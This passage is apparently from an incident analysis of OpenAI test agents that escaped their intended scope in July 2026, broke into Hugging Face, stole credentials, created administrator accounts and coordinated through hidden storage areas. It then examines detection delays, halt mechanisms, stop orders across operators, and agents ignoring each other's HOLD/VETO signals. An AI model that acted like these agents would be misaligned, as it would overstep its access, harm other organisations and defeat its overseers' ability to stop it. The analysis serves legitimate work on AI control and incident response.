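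| Delay | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hour of the first alert not given | About 11.5 days, from the agents' Internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July |
| Decision | Not given | Not given separately; stopping began 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| Execution | Lockout on 13 July, hour not given | Began at 17:37 on 19 July; time when the last run stopped not given |

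OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. Stopping all use of the research model and its close relatives took longer. On 23 July, staff reported that every job using them had ended, but on 29 July the company found another version still in use and shut it down.

Besides stopping the agents, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The administrator account from the afternoon of 19 July lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs. Anyone with its credentials could have used it during that time.

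### Thirty minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. An automated monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

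Under this rule, a run should now stop after an alert unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. In June the run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. The rule makes sense for a test because a mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time and delays research, while a missed attack may harm another company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the next step, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds don't include detection or deliberation. If staff use both 30-minute periods in full, the order comes an hour after the concerning activity surfaces, and the halt adds about 1 percent to that time.

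A 35-second delay would have been serious against Slammer, which could double four times in that period. The agents in July were much slower. More than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first disclosure of data by Hugging Face. A person who had recognised the danger on the first day could have taken several hours to decide and still prevented the break-in. The incident therefore supports the need for better detection and a rule about when to stop more than it supports the claim that human decisions are too slow.

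Events moved faster on 19 July. If OpenAI had treated that day's alert as serious and applied the new rule, it would have paused the runs by about 12:34, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that nobody would have wrongly dismissed the alert, as the on-call staff did in June. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

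OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond, and Goryachev (2026) reports that the company's stated goal is a fully automatic shutdown. This would remove the delay while people decide, but it would also end some harmless tests. A company that controls the machines can restart those tests, so automatic shutdown is easier to justify than it would be for a hospital's computers.

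### When the agents belong to somebody else

The 35-second halt is possible because OpenAI runs the machines, knows which jobs are on them and has the authority to stop them. Hugging Face had none of these advantages. It could close its own systems, and it asked the cloud company Modal to cut the agents off from a customer's program they had taken over. But it could not stop the agents at their source because it did not know whose they were. In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had not identified the model behind the attack.

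OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July; Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own records. By then, a week had passed since the lockout, and OpenAI had already begun stopping the runs for another reason.

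If many independent operators run the agents, each operator has to receive a stop order, believe it and obey it. Operators are hard to convince because a competitor or an attacker could send a false order. The matching credentials and server name helped because each company could check them against its own records, much as a Vigilante receiver could test an alert. Collecting such evidence takes time, and the agents may keep running until the operator accepts it.

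Stop signals can fail among independent participants, as they did on the agents' own message board. Agents posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposed action, so that they would not interfere with each other's work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often respected these messages, but some ignored them, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, which let others check who had sent them but could not make anyone obey. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

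Governments could give stop orders legal force. Goryachev describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require powerful AI systems to have a means of shutdown and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. As of 4 September, the bill was with a House committee. Operators would have to obey the order, but an official would still have to learn of the incident and decide whether to order a shutdown. The bill would also do little about a worm like Guan and colleagues', which runs its model on captured machines whose owners may not know it is there.

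Even willing operators may not all act in time. Suppose 20 companies run the agents, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of stopping them within an hour of an order. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Any agents still running could continue the attack, just as a worm in the Internet Quarantine simulations kept spreading through the few routes that had no filter.
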